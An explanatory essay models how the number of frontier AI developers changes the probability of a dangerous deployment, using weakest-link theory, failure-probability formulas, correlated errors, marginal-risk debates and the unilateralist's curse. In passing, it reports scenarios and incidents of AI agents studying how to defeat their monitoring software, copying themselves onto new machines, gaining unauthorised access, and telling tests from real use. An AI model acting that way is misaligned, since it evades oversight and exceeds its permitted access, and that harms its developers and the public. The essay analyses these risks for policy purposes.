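# How the number of frontier AI developers affects the chance that no one deploys a dangerous system

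## What has to go right for no one to deploy a dangerous AI system?

A small number of companies train the world's most capable AI models, and each decides, under rules that are still mostly voluntary, when a new model is safe enough to use. Many researchers think that a sufficiently capable model could cause a catastrophe or help someone else cause one. If a single bad decision is enough to cause a catastrophe, one company's caution does not protect people from another company's carelessness. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that even if OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dealt with every risk from its own systems, other developers might still deploy dangerous ones. The number of developers should therefore matter, but how much it matters, and whether more developers raise or lower the risk, depends on how the danger works.

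### Developers and deployments

A *frontier developer* is an organisation able to train an AI model at or near the highest capability then available. Cost keeps the group small. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected the largest training runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, more than any university or start-up could raise. Belfield concluded that governments could concentrate on five to ten very large companies. This assumes, as Belfield acknowledges, that better models will keep needing more computing power. A big improvement in algorithms, or a way to spread training across many sites, would let more organisations become frontier developers.

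Governments often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained it, so legislators tend to use computing power instead to decide which developers to regulate. California's Senate Bill 53, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations. It places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Computing power is only a proxy for capability, as the legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings, where it warned that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

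*Deployment* means putting a model to use, which a company can do in three ways. It can use the model internally, for instance to write its own code and run its own experiments. It can sell access to the model while keeping it on computers the company controls, so that the company can monitor how customers use it, add filters or switch it off. Or it can publish the model's *weights*, the numerical parameters that determine how the model turns an input into an output, for anyone to download. Developers cannot recall published weights, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, and users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody is monitoring it.

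Internal use is not clearly the mildest of these. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. They may also have powers there that customers never get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) considers systems that can call on other AI systems, modify the code those systems depend on and launch new training runs. It notes that legal duties apply mainly when a company releases a system to outsiders. In the California bill, "deploy" covers only making a model available to third parties. Separate provisions on internal use require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from it, by default every three months.

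A thief can also make a model public even if its developer has resolved never to release it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) lists theft among the ways dangerous capabilities could spread, alongside AI agents that copy their own software out of the company.

### What makes a deployment dangerous

A *dangerous deployment* is one that could cause a catastrophe on a large scale, through misuse or through loss of control.

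The usual example of misuse is a biological weapon. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* relays a more recent warning from an international group of experts, who think that AI's growing skill at tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise an attacker needs. An attacker also needs materials, and nobody has a good measure of how much the need for them still holds attackers back.

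Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Clymer and colleagues describe how this might begin inside a developer. In their scenario, AI agents working as researchers use computing power meant for experiments to study how to defeat the software that monitors them, or to copy themselves onto new machines. This could happen without any outsider's involvement, and the company may not know what is running on its own servers. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence up to December 2025, judged that the systems of that time could not pose such risks. That judgement is now dated, since by November 2026 *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reported that models had found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Those incidents fall far short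 of catastrophe, but a system would need the same skills to escape control.

Definitions of "catastrophe" vary widely. The California bill defines it as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or intangible harm on a comparable scale. Even with that higher threshold, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks they considered at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, assuming business as usual. These estimates are opinions, and including "intangible harm" makes the definition broad. The threshold matters because a country can absorb an accident that kills sixty people and tighten its rules afterwards. The idea that one developer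 could determine the outcome for everyone makes most sense for catastrophes near the upper end of this range.

### Hirshleifer's island

Economists had a theory of this kind of dependence long before anyone applied it to AI. A public good benefits everyone once it exists, whether or not they helped pay for it. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that people's contributions to such a good can combine in different ways. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates these with city walls. The strength of a single wall may depend on the sum of all the builders' work. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters, which economists call the "best shot" case. If a wall's height varies along its length, the city is only as safe as the lowest point. This is a *weakest-link problem*, in which the least careful participant determines the outcome for everyone.

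Hirshleifer's example was Anarchia, a low-lying island threatened by a rising sea. Each inhabitant builds a dyke along a stretch of the coast, and the water comes in over the lowest dyke.

The theory is more encouraging than the picture of Anarchia suggests. People who skimp there flood themselves along with their neighbours, so they can't live off others' work as they could if everyone's contributions were added together. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, reproduces a two-person version from a textbook. Contributing costs 1, and each person receives 2 only if both contribute. Each therefore gains 1 if both contribute, loses 1 by contributing alone, and gets zero if neither contributes. Each person does best by matching the other, and since both prefer that they both contribute, there is some hope that they will. Laboratory evidence is consistent with this.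 Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had players move in turn and found that free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under best shot.

On Anarchia, adding people reduces protection only by making it more likely that someone joins whose effort costs more than that of anyone already there. Varian supposes that everyone values safety equally but that effort costs some people more than others. Write P(x) for the chance that the defence holds when the lowest effort is x, and c for what a unit of effort costs a given person. Each person is willing to add effort until the next unit costs more than the extra protection is worth, but nobody gains by exceeding the lowest effort among the others. In the best outcome they can reach without coordination, they all stop where P′(x), the gain from a little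 more effort, equals the largest c in the group. If new people arrive at random, the largest c tends to rise, and protection falls. If the newcomers are exactly like the people already there, protection stays the same.

Unlike the islanders, who gain no advantage over their neighbours by building a low dyke, AI developers compete with one another. A developer that slows down to invest in safety falls behind its competitors, while the benefit goes to society at large. For this reason, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* treats AI safety as a collective-action problem. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that this kind of rivalry removes much of the reason for Hirshleifer's optimism.

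Brooks instead objects to the example itself. An islander who distrusts the neighbour can build a dyke around all of their own land, including the inner border. On a square island split equally between two people, this takes three side lengths of dyke instead of two. This is expensive, but it protects the islander even if the neighbour is lazy.

It is an open question whether society can become resilient to dangerous AI. Resilience might come from better-protected infrastructure, or from institutions that can respond quickly to a new threat. Clymer and colleagues are uncertain how attack and defence will balance across the various catastrophic risks, and say that the spread of capabilities could strengthen defenders as well as attackers. They also point out that protective measures take time, so their success depends heavily on how long a government has between learning of a dangerous capability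 and that capability reaching malicious or irresponsible people. They advise caution until someone demonstrates that society is resilient, which seems right when the harm could be irreversible.

"One developer is enough" can mean three things, and the differences become clear with numbers. In an invented example, four developers each run a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic deployment, and a fifth, less careful developer runs a 5 percent chance. A sixth, as careful as the first four, then joins.

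### The least careful developer alone fixes the risk

This case is Anarchia taken literally. In Polborn's model, all developers work on variants of the same technology, which causes a catastrophe if taken past a threshold that none of them knows. The overall risk therefore depends only on the developer that goes furthest. Polborn starts from the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. If one bomb of a given size did not ignite it, a second bomb of the same size would not either. With the invented figures, the risk is 5 percent and does not change when the sixth developer joins.

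This picture is right only if the danger comes from something all the developers share, so that those who take equal precautions either all fail or all succeed. The harm must also reach everyone. If a country can protect itself against whatever the careless developer releases, that developer no longer determines how safe the others are.

### Each developer is a separate chance of failure

Here the risk comes from failures particular to one company, such as a skipped test or an employee who steals the weights. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) takes this view, in which more actors mean higher odds that one of them makes a catastrophic error. Every developer has to avoid such an error, so their individual chances of success are multiplied together. With the invented figures, the total risk is about 8.7 percent. The sixth developer raises it to about 9.7 percent, even though it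 is as careful as any of the others.

The risks add up like this only if developers' mistakes are at least partly independent. Developers that share methods, data and tests may also share blind spots, and such *correlated failure* brings the total back down towards 5 percent. Each deployment must also be able to do its damage before anyone can contain it. If the first accident is survivable, and governments and companies learn from it, the later risks shrink. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, so containing one would depend entirely on defences.

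### Only the first developer to succeed matters

Some race models, in which developers trade safety against the chance of finishing first, have a single winner. Polborn describes one by Armstrong and colleagues from 2016. Once one team succeeds, all the others stop, so whether there is a catastrophe depends on how careful the winner was. If each developer in the example is equally likely to win, the risk is 1.8 percent with five developers and about 1.7 percent with six, because the extra developer makes the careless one less likely to finish first. That result takes each developer's care and speed as given. If cutting corners makes a developer faster, the careless one is more likely to win, and the risk moves back towards 5 percent.

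This reading needs the strongest assumptions about the world. A single success has to end the contest. Nobody can be able to contain the harm from a careless winner, but a careful winner must be able to stop the remaining developers or protect everyone from what they release later. Otherwise the other developers carry on, each with its own chance of failure. The leading companies have so far released one model after another without ending the competition, so this reading can only apply to a future system far more powerful than its rivals.

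### Outside checks

A government can inspect developers instead of relying on each one to be careful. *Coverage* is the share of firms, plants or products that a regulator checks in a given period. The *detection rate* is the chance that a check finds a serious fault that is there. *Regulatory capacity* is the number of thorough checks the regulator can carry out in that period. If the number of firms grows and capacity stays the same, coverage falls. Even a regulator that checks every firm misses half of the serious faults if its detection rate is one half. Detection has also become harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

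Which developers a regulator with limited capacity should focus on depends on which reading is true. If the least careful developer determines the risk, the regulator should find that developer. If only the first developer to succeed matters, it should inspect whoever is in the lead. The regulator's task is hardest if each developer has a separate chance of failure, because every unchecked developer adds to the risk.

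Making developers pay for the damage they cause is not a full substitute. Varian shows that strict liability, under which whoever causes a failure pays regardless of fault, does not in general produce enough care in weakest-link cases. Someone who expects full compensation for a flood has little reason to maintain their own stretch of dyke. A negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of due care and only those who fall below it pay, does better.

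American states have begun regulating AI by requiring disclosure. Laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. California allows a large developer to publish the summary of its risk assessments on the same day it deploys the model.

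## How fast does the chance of no dangerous deployment fall as developers are added?

The arithmetic is simple if each developer is a separate chance of failure. Call p the chance that one developer makes a dangerous deployment in a given year, so that its chance of getting through the year without one is 1 − p. Suppose there are N developers with the same p, and what goes wrong at one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all of them get through the year is then 1 − p multiplied by itself N times:

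P(none) = (1 − p)^N

Nobody knows p, each developer's yearly chance of deploying a dangerous system. With an invented figure of 2 percent, the chance of a year without a dangerous deployment is 94 percent for three developers, 89 percent for six, 78 percent for twelve and 55 percent for thirty. When the number of developers times p is small, the total risk is close to that product, so doubling the number of developers nearly doubles the risk. For larger groups, the product overstates the risk. For thirty developers it gives 60 percent instead of 45 percent, because it counts a year more than once when more than one developer deploys a dangerous system.

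Other fields use the same formula. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) applies it to a world in which many people could each build a weapon that ends civilisation. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or about 1 in 200 per year across the hundred reactors it expected the United States to have by about 1980.

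A government can use the formula to work out how safe each developer has to be. For a 99 percent chance of a year with no dangerous deployment, each developer's annual chance of one, p, must be no more than 1 − 0.99^(1/N). That limit is about 1 in 300 with three developers and about 1 in 3,000 with thirty.

Confirming that developers had met the stricter standard would be very hard. Thirty developers who just met it would together produce one dangerous deployment a century, so a decade without one would be weak evidence that they had met it. The nuclear industry has a much longer record, and even there the early calculation looks too optimistic. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) counts four core-melt accidents in 14,766 commercial reactor-years up to the end of 2011. That is one per 3,700 reactor-years, about five times the rate in the *Reactor Safety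 Study*, though that study covered only American water-cooled designs and the count is worldwide. With so few accidents, the true rate could be anywhere from about one per 1,400 reactor-years to one per 13,500.

All these calculations assume that p stays the same when N changes, so they leave out any effect of competition on how careful developers are. They also take p as given, whether it comes from errors of judgement, theft or anything else.

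They also treat the developer as the natural unit, which is questionable. Nuclear engineers count reactors, regardless of how many companies own them. A company that deploys ten models a year has more chances to fail than a company that deploys one. If two companies merge and continue both research programmes, N falls by one, but the risk may not fall at all. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of competing AI companies, calculates risk under two assumptions. In the main version, the industry's total danger at a given pace of research is the same regardless of the number of companies. Gan chose this assumption to isolate the effects of competition, not to estimate how much danger another real company would add. In the alternative version, each company adds a fixed amount of danger, as in the formula above. Total risk then rises with each added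 company in all the cases Gan calculated, which range from one company to five.

### Risk over several years

Over T years the formula becomes (1 − p)^(NT), so years and developers are interchangeable. Three developers over ten years have the same 55 percent chance of avoiding a dangerous deployment as thirty developers over one year. Thirty developers over ten years have a chance of about 0.2 percent. Sotos derives that a catastrophe becomes as likely as not after about 0.7/(Np) years, where N is the number of actors and p is the yearly chance for each. At 2 percent, that is about twelve years for three developers and a little over one year for thirty.

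Economists often use a *hazard rate* instead, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time and across independent developers, so this method can handle developers who enter or leave partway through and risks that change over time. A total hazard of H corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year, or a probability of about 11 percent.

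The risks will probably change over time. Gan's main scenario covers 18 months in which AI systems do more and more of the work of AI research. Gan assumes a 75 percent total chance of catastrophe over that period, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months. If the hazard is concentrated like this, the number of developers still active in those months matters far more than the number over the preceding decade.

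Experience can move p in the opposite direction. The *Reactor Safety Study* advised against forecasting the risk in 2000 by multiplying the risk per reactor by a thousand reactors, because accidents per unit generally fall as an industry builds more units and learns from them. Rose and Sweeting found some support for this. On the longer of their two lists of nuclear accidents and incidents, the yearly rate per reactor fell from 0.01 in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010, though a plot of the shorter list showed no sign of learning.

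Developers can also learn from near misses. *Safety Cases* (2024), which discusses how a developer might argue that its systems are safe to deploy, considers the same formula for a developer running many AI systems at once and rejects it. If staff catch one system competently trying to copy its weights out of the company, they will watch similar systems more closely, and the next attempt is less likely to work. The relevant risk is then that an attempt succeeds before any has been caught. A near miss at one company reduces the risk at others only if companies tell one another what they caught.

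A serious but survivable accident could have a larger effect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns that after a disaster, public pressure might force governments to hold back the whole industry, which would lower every developer's p at once. Assuming a constant p over many years therefore probably overstates the later risk, unless the first failure is catastrophic.

### When developers differ

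If developers have different chances of failure, the formula becomes (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) and so on, with one term for each developer. Suppose five developers each have a 0.5 percent chance of a dangerous deployment and a sixth has a 10 percent chance. The chance of at least one dangerous deployment is then about 12.2 percent. It would fall to about 2.5 percent if the sixth developer left, but only to about 11.8 percent if one of the other five left. Both changes leave five developers, so the risk can depend more on which developers there are than on how many.

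Sotos considers the extreme case, in which a single actor is certain to use the weapon. Civilisation then ends however few others have it and however careful they are. With one very reckless developer, the separate-chances formula therefore gives nearly the same result as Hirshleifer's island, where protection from flooding depends only on the lowest dyke.

Real developers seem to differ. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on their safety practices, using evidence up to June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale that runs to 4.3. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed, and Mistral came last with 0.33. The grades are a poor substitute for p. They partly reward openness, and all three companies that failed were among the four that did not answer the institute's survey. They also don't account for capability, and a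 careless company can't cause a catastrophe if its model is too weak. Even so, the gap is so wide that it is hard to believe p is the same for every developer.

The number of developers still matters, because a larger group is more likely to contain a reckless member. If each developer has a 10 percent chance of being reckless, the chance that a group contains at least one reckless developer is 27 percent for three developers, 47 percent for six, 72 percent for twelve and 96 percent for thirty. Using the same figures as before for careful and reckless developers, a newcomer of unknown character has an average chance of failure of 1.45 percent, of which 1 percentage point comes from the possibility that it is reckless. A government able to recognise reckless newcomers and keep them out could therefore avoid about two thirds of the added risk without capping the number of developers. Without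 such screening, the cost of training a frontier model would still keep out developers with too little money, but there is no obvious reason why it would keep out reckless ones.

### When developers fail together

The formula's least realistic assumption is that developers fail independently. At the opposite extreme, their failures are perfectly correlated, so either every developer deploys a dangerous system or none does. The total risk is then p (2 percent in the running example), however many developers there are.

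Reliability engineers have a simple model for the ground in between, the beta-factor model. As PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, a help page for engineering software, describes it, parts of a system either fail singly or all fail at once from a common cause. Let β be the fraction of each developer's risk that comes from the common cause. A year without a dangerous deployment requires that the common cause does not strike and that no developer fails for reasons of its own:

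P(none) = (1 − βp) × (1 − (1 − β)p)^N

When β is 0, this is the original formula, and when β is 1, it reduces to 1 − p. The table gives the chance of a year with no dangerous deployment when p is 2 percent.

| Developers | No common cause (β = 0) | Half the risk (β = 0.5) | Nine tenths (β = 0.9) | All of it (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| 6 | 89% | 93% | 97% | 98% |
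| 12 | 78% | 88% | 96% | 98% |
| 30 | 55% | 73% | 92% | 98% |

The number of developers matters unless a common cause accounts for nearly all of each developer's risk. Even if that share is nine tenths, thirty developers are about three times as likely as three to include one that deploys a dangerous system. The model is crude because it leaves out causes that affect some developers but not others, such as a flaw in an open-weight model that four companies have built on.

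Engineers usually fear failures that share a common cause. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, explains that such failures can defeat redundancy. A plant with three backup pumps is in trouble only if all three break, so engineers worry about a flood that reaches all of them. With AI developers, one failure is enough for a catastrophe, so it is better for failures to coincide than to be spread over many years. This helps only if p stays the same, and p may rise if every developer adopts the same flawed safety method. A shared failure may also leave no unaffected developer with the staff and trustworthy models to help contain it.

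An estimated accident rate depends on whether failures with a shared cause count as one accident or several. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011, but Rose and Sweeting count them as one accident because a single earthquake and tsunami caused all three. Treating them as independent failures would have raised their estimate from 1 in 3,700 reactor-years to about 1 in 2,500.

A flaw that many models share might cause several developers to fail at once. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more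 accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The finding about accurate models is the worrying one here, because frontier developers are by definition the ones with the most capable models.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions with known outcomes. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The paper suggests this may be because the companies train on much of the same internet text, use human feedback in similar ways and build on the same basic architecture. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such findings depend on which models and questions researchers compare, and on how much agreement they expect from independent models. Even unrelated models may well make the same mistake on a misleading question.

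Models giving the same wrong answer is also very different from developers making the same dangerous deployment, though testing could link the two. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, and the graders marked wrong answers as right when they had made the same mistake themselves. If developers rely on AI models to check other models for dangerous behaviour, the developers might all overlook the same fault.

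Safety methods are another possible common cause of failure. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines the conditions under which different techniques stop working. Some may fail above a certain level of capability or after a sudden jump in capabilities, and others may fail on a model that hides its aims from its developer. Two companies using different techniques can still both fail if the same condition defeats both techniques. Theft of weights and skipped tests, by contrast, are mostly specific to one company. This suggests that β lies between the extremes, but nobody has measured it.

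Uncertainty about the technology has much the same effect as a common cause. Suppose there is an even chance that p is zero for everyone, because the technology is safe, and an even chance that p is 4 percent for everyone. The average is still 2 percent, but with thirty developers the chance of a year with no dangerous deployment rises from 55 to 65 percent. With three developers it hardly changes. One year with no dangerous deployment among thirty developers would also raise the chance that the technology is safe from 50 to 77 percent.

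### How much does one more developer add?

This arithmetic matters to developers in practice because some of their policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Many developers now assess *marginal risk*, which *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes as how much a model increases risk compared with some baseline, such as a world in which an attacker has no AI model. GovAI considers this sensible in general, but the companies with these policies have begun to use competitors' models as the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which kind of baseline they use.

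David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, attacked the idea of marginal risk in *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He imagines a laboratory that has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that its conduct would not become acceptable if its staff learned that another laboratory was just as careless. Krueger also argues that marginal risk is not small. With only three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should "naively" be three to ten times lower than the total.

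A commenter replied with a counterexample in which three developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of building an AI able to kill everyone, and a 10 percent chance of aligning it well enough that it does not. The first such AI determines the outcome, because a well-aligned one would prevent dangerous ones from arising later. The chance that at least one developer builds such an AI is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent, and the first one has a 90 percent chance of being misaligned, so the chance that everyone dies is 89.28 percent. The same calculation gives 72 percent for one developer and 86.4 percent for two. The third developer therefore adds less than three percentage points, whereas under Krueger's rule it would add about a third of the total risk.

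Krueger accepted the correction and added a footnote to the post with two reasons the naive figure is too high. When two AIs would each have killed everyone, the second makes no difference, and developers using similar technology may fail together. Krueger also noted that more developers mean fiercer competition, which might encourage them to take more risks, but still held that the naive figure becomes more accurate as the risk gets smaller.

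If each developer independently has probability p of deploying a dangerous system, adding one more to a group of N raises the total risk by p(1 − p)^N, the new developer's chance of deploying one multiplied by the chance that none of the others do. When p is 0.1 percent, the others almost certainly don't, so the third of three developers adds almost exactly a third of the total risk. When p is 72 percent, there is only about an 8 percent chance that neither of the first two deploys a dangerous system, so the third adds less than six percentage points.

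In the commenter's example, by contrast, the first developer to reach the deadly level determines the outcome. If each developer still has an 80 percent chance of reaching that level, but is 99 percent likely to align its system, the risk is 0.96 percent with two developers and 0.99 percent with three. The third developer still adds little risk because one of the other two was almost certain to reach the deadly level anyway. The number of developers matters in this version only if each is unlikely to reach that level.

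Measuring a developer's risk against its competitors' is most misleading when the risks are large. If three developers each have an independent 72 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 98 percent, and it would fall only to 92 percent if one of them dropped out. Each could correctly report that its own marginal risk was under six percentage points, but the three marginal risks would add up to less than a fifth of the total.

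## Why does a larger group of well-meaning developers make a mistaken release more likely?

The formula for separate chances of failure takes p, each developer's chance of a dangerous deployment, as given. Part of p comes from errors of judgement, which would remain even if every developer were careful and unselfish and had no competitors. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that a group of such people still goes ahead with harmful projects too often, and does so more often as it grows. They called this the *unilateralist's curse*.

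In one hypothetical example, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help others prepare defences, or help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. In a real case, the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and had not.

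A decision to publish a model's weights has the same structure. Nobody can reverse it, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* notes that it rests solely on the developer's judgement, with no shared standards. Well-meaning people can disagree about whether publication does more good than harm. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* weighs deaths from pandemics against the safety research that outsiders can do with an open model. Companies disagree too. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign an open letter urging the American government not to restrict open-weight models.

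### The most optimistic estimate decides

Suppose N developers are considering the same action, whose true value to the world is V. None of them knows V. Each has an estimate equal to V plus a random error, independent of the others' errors, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are as likely to be too low as too high, so no developer is biased. Write F(x) for the chance that an error is smaller than x. When the action is harmful, a developer correctly holds back if its error is smaller than −V, so

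P(at least one acts) = 1 − F(−V)^N

If the true value of a release, V, is −1 and developers' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single developer wrongly releases the system 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one does so is 40 percent with three developers, 58 percent with five and 82 percent with ten. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas proved in a 2013 draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* that this chance approaches certainty as the group grows, unless errors have an upper limit too small to make the harmful release look good.

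One developer is enough to release the system, so the highest estimate determines whether it is released. As the group grows, the average of independent estimates gets closer to the true value, but the highest estimate moves further above the true value. In this example, the highest estimate averages −0.15 with three developers, +0.16 with five and +0.54 with ten.

The chance of a mistaken release depends on how large the developers' errors are relative to the harm. If V were −3, at least one of ten developers would mistakenly release the system only about 1 percent of the time. But developers could misjudge even a very large harm from dangerous AI, because the harm is uncertain and there is little past experience to estimate it from. Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that estimates of rare, extreme harms depend heavily on theoretical models, so people reach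 very different answers and the curse gets stronger.

Armstrong also thinks that existing institutions limit the curse in much of ordinary life. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such problems. The curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and Armstrong expected future AI to involve all three. American state laws on AI still rely mainly on disclosure, so a developer's own decision is often the last check before release.

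Group size raises the risk less when developers share errors, much as correlated failures make the total risk lower than the formula for independent chances gives. If half the variance of each developer's error is common to all five, the chance of a mistaken release falls from 58 to about 41 percent.

### Raising the bar, voting and sharing information

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people who could each act alone for the common good should do so less often, by enough to offset the group's tendency to act too often. They can do this without communicating if each requires a higher estimated value before acting. In the example, five developers return to the single-developer error rate of 16 percent if each releases only when its estimate is above about 0.83. For ten developers, the threshold is about 1.12.

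These thresholds are chosen for a project whose value is −1, but the developers would not know that value. Bostrom and colleagues therefore also calculate the best threshold when the value is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. That threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four.

It helps more if the developers talk to each other. The table shows the chance that five developers go ahead with a harmful action (V = −1) and with a beneficial one (V = +1), under the same assumptions about errors.

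| How the five decide | Harmful action goes ahead | Beneficial action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on any estimate above zero | 58% | nearly 100% |
| Each acts on an estimate above 0.83 | 16% | 99% |
| One of them decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They act on the average of their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Any one of them can veto | 0.01% | 42% |

Acting on the average requires the developers to share everything they know. That may be impossible if the information is dangerous, as with test results that describe how to make a pathogen. Developers who have shared everything may still disagree, which is one reason to vote.

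If only those able to act can vote, the vote excludes everyone else the action would affect, as well as people who never acquired the ability because they thought the action was a bad idea. Excluding this second group could seriously bias a vote among frontier AI developers, since it would leave out anyone who had decided that frontier AI was too dangerous to build. A vote also achieves little if one participant intends to go ahead regardless.

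Developers could instead defer to laws or customs that discourage acting alone. National laws only shift the problem from developers to countries, because the most optimistic country will permit what the others forbid. Scientists have sometimes made such customs themselves. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and the pause held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975.

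AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* describes a looser custom among AI companies, an unspoken consensus that open models should stay behind the most capable closed ones, and argues against it. OpenAI approved the release of its open model GPT-OSS partly because it was weaker than the company's closed models. Such a custom fails as soon as one capable developer ignores it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai published no safety framework for its open model GLM-5.2.

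Conformity can also do harm. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against doing so. Bostrom and colleagues concede that applying their principle throughout history might have done more harm than good, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses that concession to argue against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so conformist that some excess of independent action was useful. A stronger reply for dangerous AI is that humanity survived the mistakes of past mavericks, so we can learn little from history about an action that might be catastrophic and irreversible.

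### When any one developer can veto

The curse also works in reverse when an action needs everyone's consent. The most pessimistic member of the group then decides, and good actions are blocked too often. With five developers and a true value of +1, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one of them blocks the action. Any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution, and some treaties take effect only after every signatory ratifies them. A safety agreement among AI developers that needed every signature would have the same weakness.

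A veto may still be justified, however, when the decision is whether to release a dangerous model. In the table, it stops 58 percent of beneficial actions but lets through only one harmful action in ten thousand. If a wrongful release could kill millions and a wrongful delay means waiting some months for a better product, blocking too much is the less harmful mistake. The case for a veto weakens if the delayed model would have saved many lives or helped defend against other dangerous systems.

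### Would rational developers correct for the curse?

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, accepts the mathematics but objects that acting on one's own estimate without further thought is irrational. Bostrom and colleagues themselves compare the problem to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Rational bidders bid below their own estimates to allow for this.

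A developer can reason in a similar way. Its decision to release matters only if nobody else releases. If the others would have released after a favourable test, the fact that they haven't means their tests were unfavourable, so the developer's own favourable result is probably a mistake.

The post uses a simpler model, in which an action is equally likely to be good or bad and each person privately receives a signal, good or bad, that is right with probability p. Suppose n people all act on good signals. Someone with a good signal who imagines being the only one to act must assume that the other n − 1 signals were bad. The chance that the action is good is then

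1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n − 2))

With fifteen people and signals that are right 75 percent of the time, that is less than one in a million. Nobody should act on a good signal if everyone else is acting on theirs.

But if everyone stays silent whatever their signal, silence no longer carries any information, and a good signal becomes a reason to act again. The post finds a balance in which people act on a good signal about 15 percent of the time in this case. A harmful action then goes ahead about 43 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if everyone simply follows their signal. As the group grows further, the chance of a harmful action under this balance settles at about 42 percent instead of climbing towards 100.

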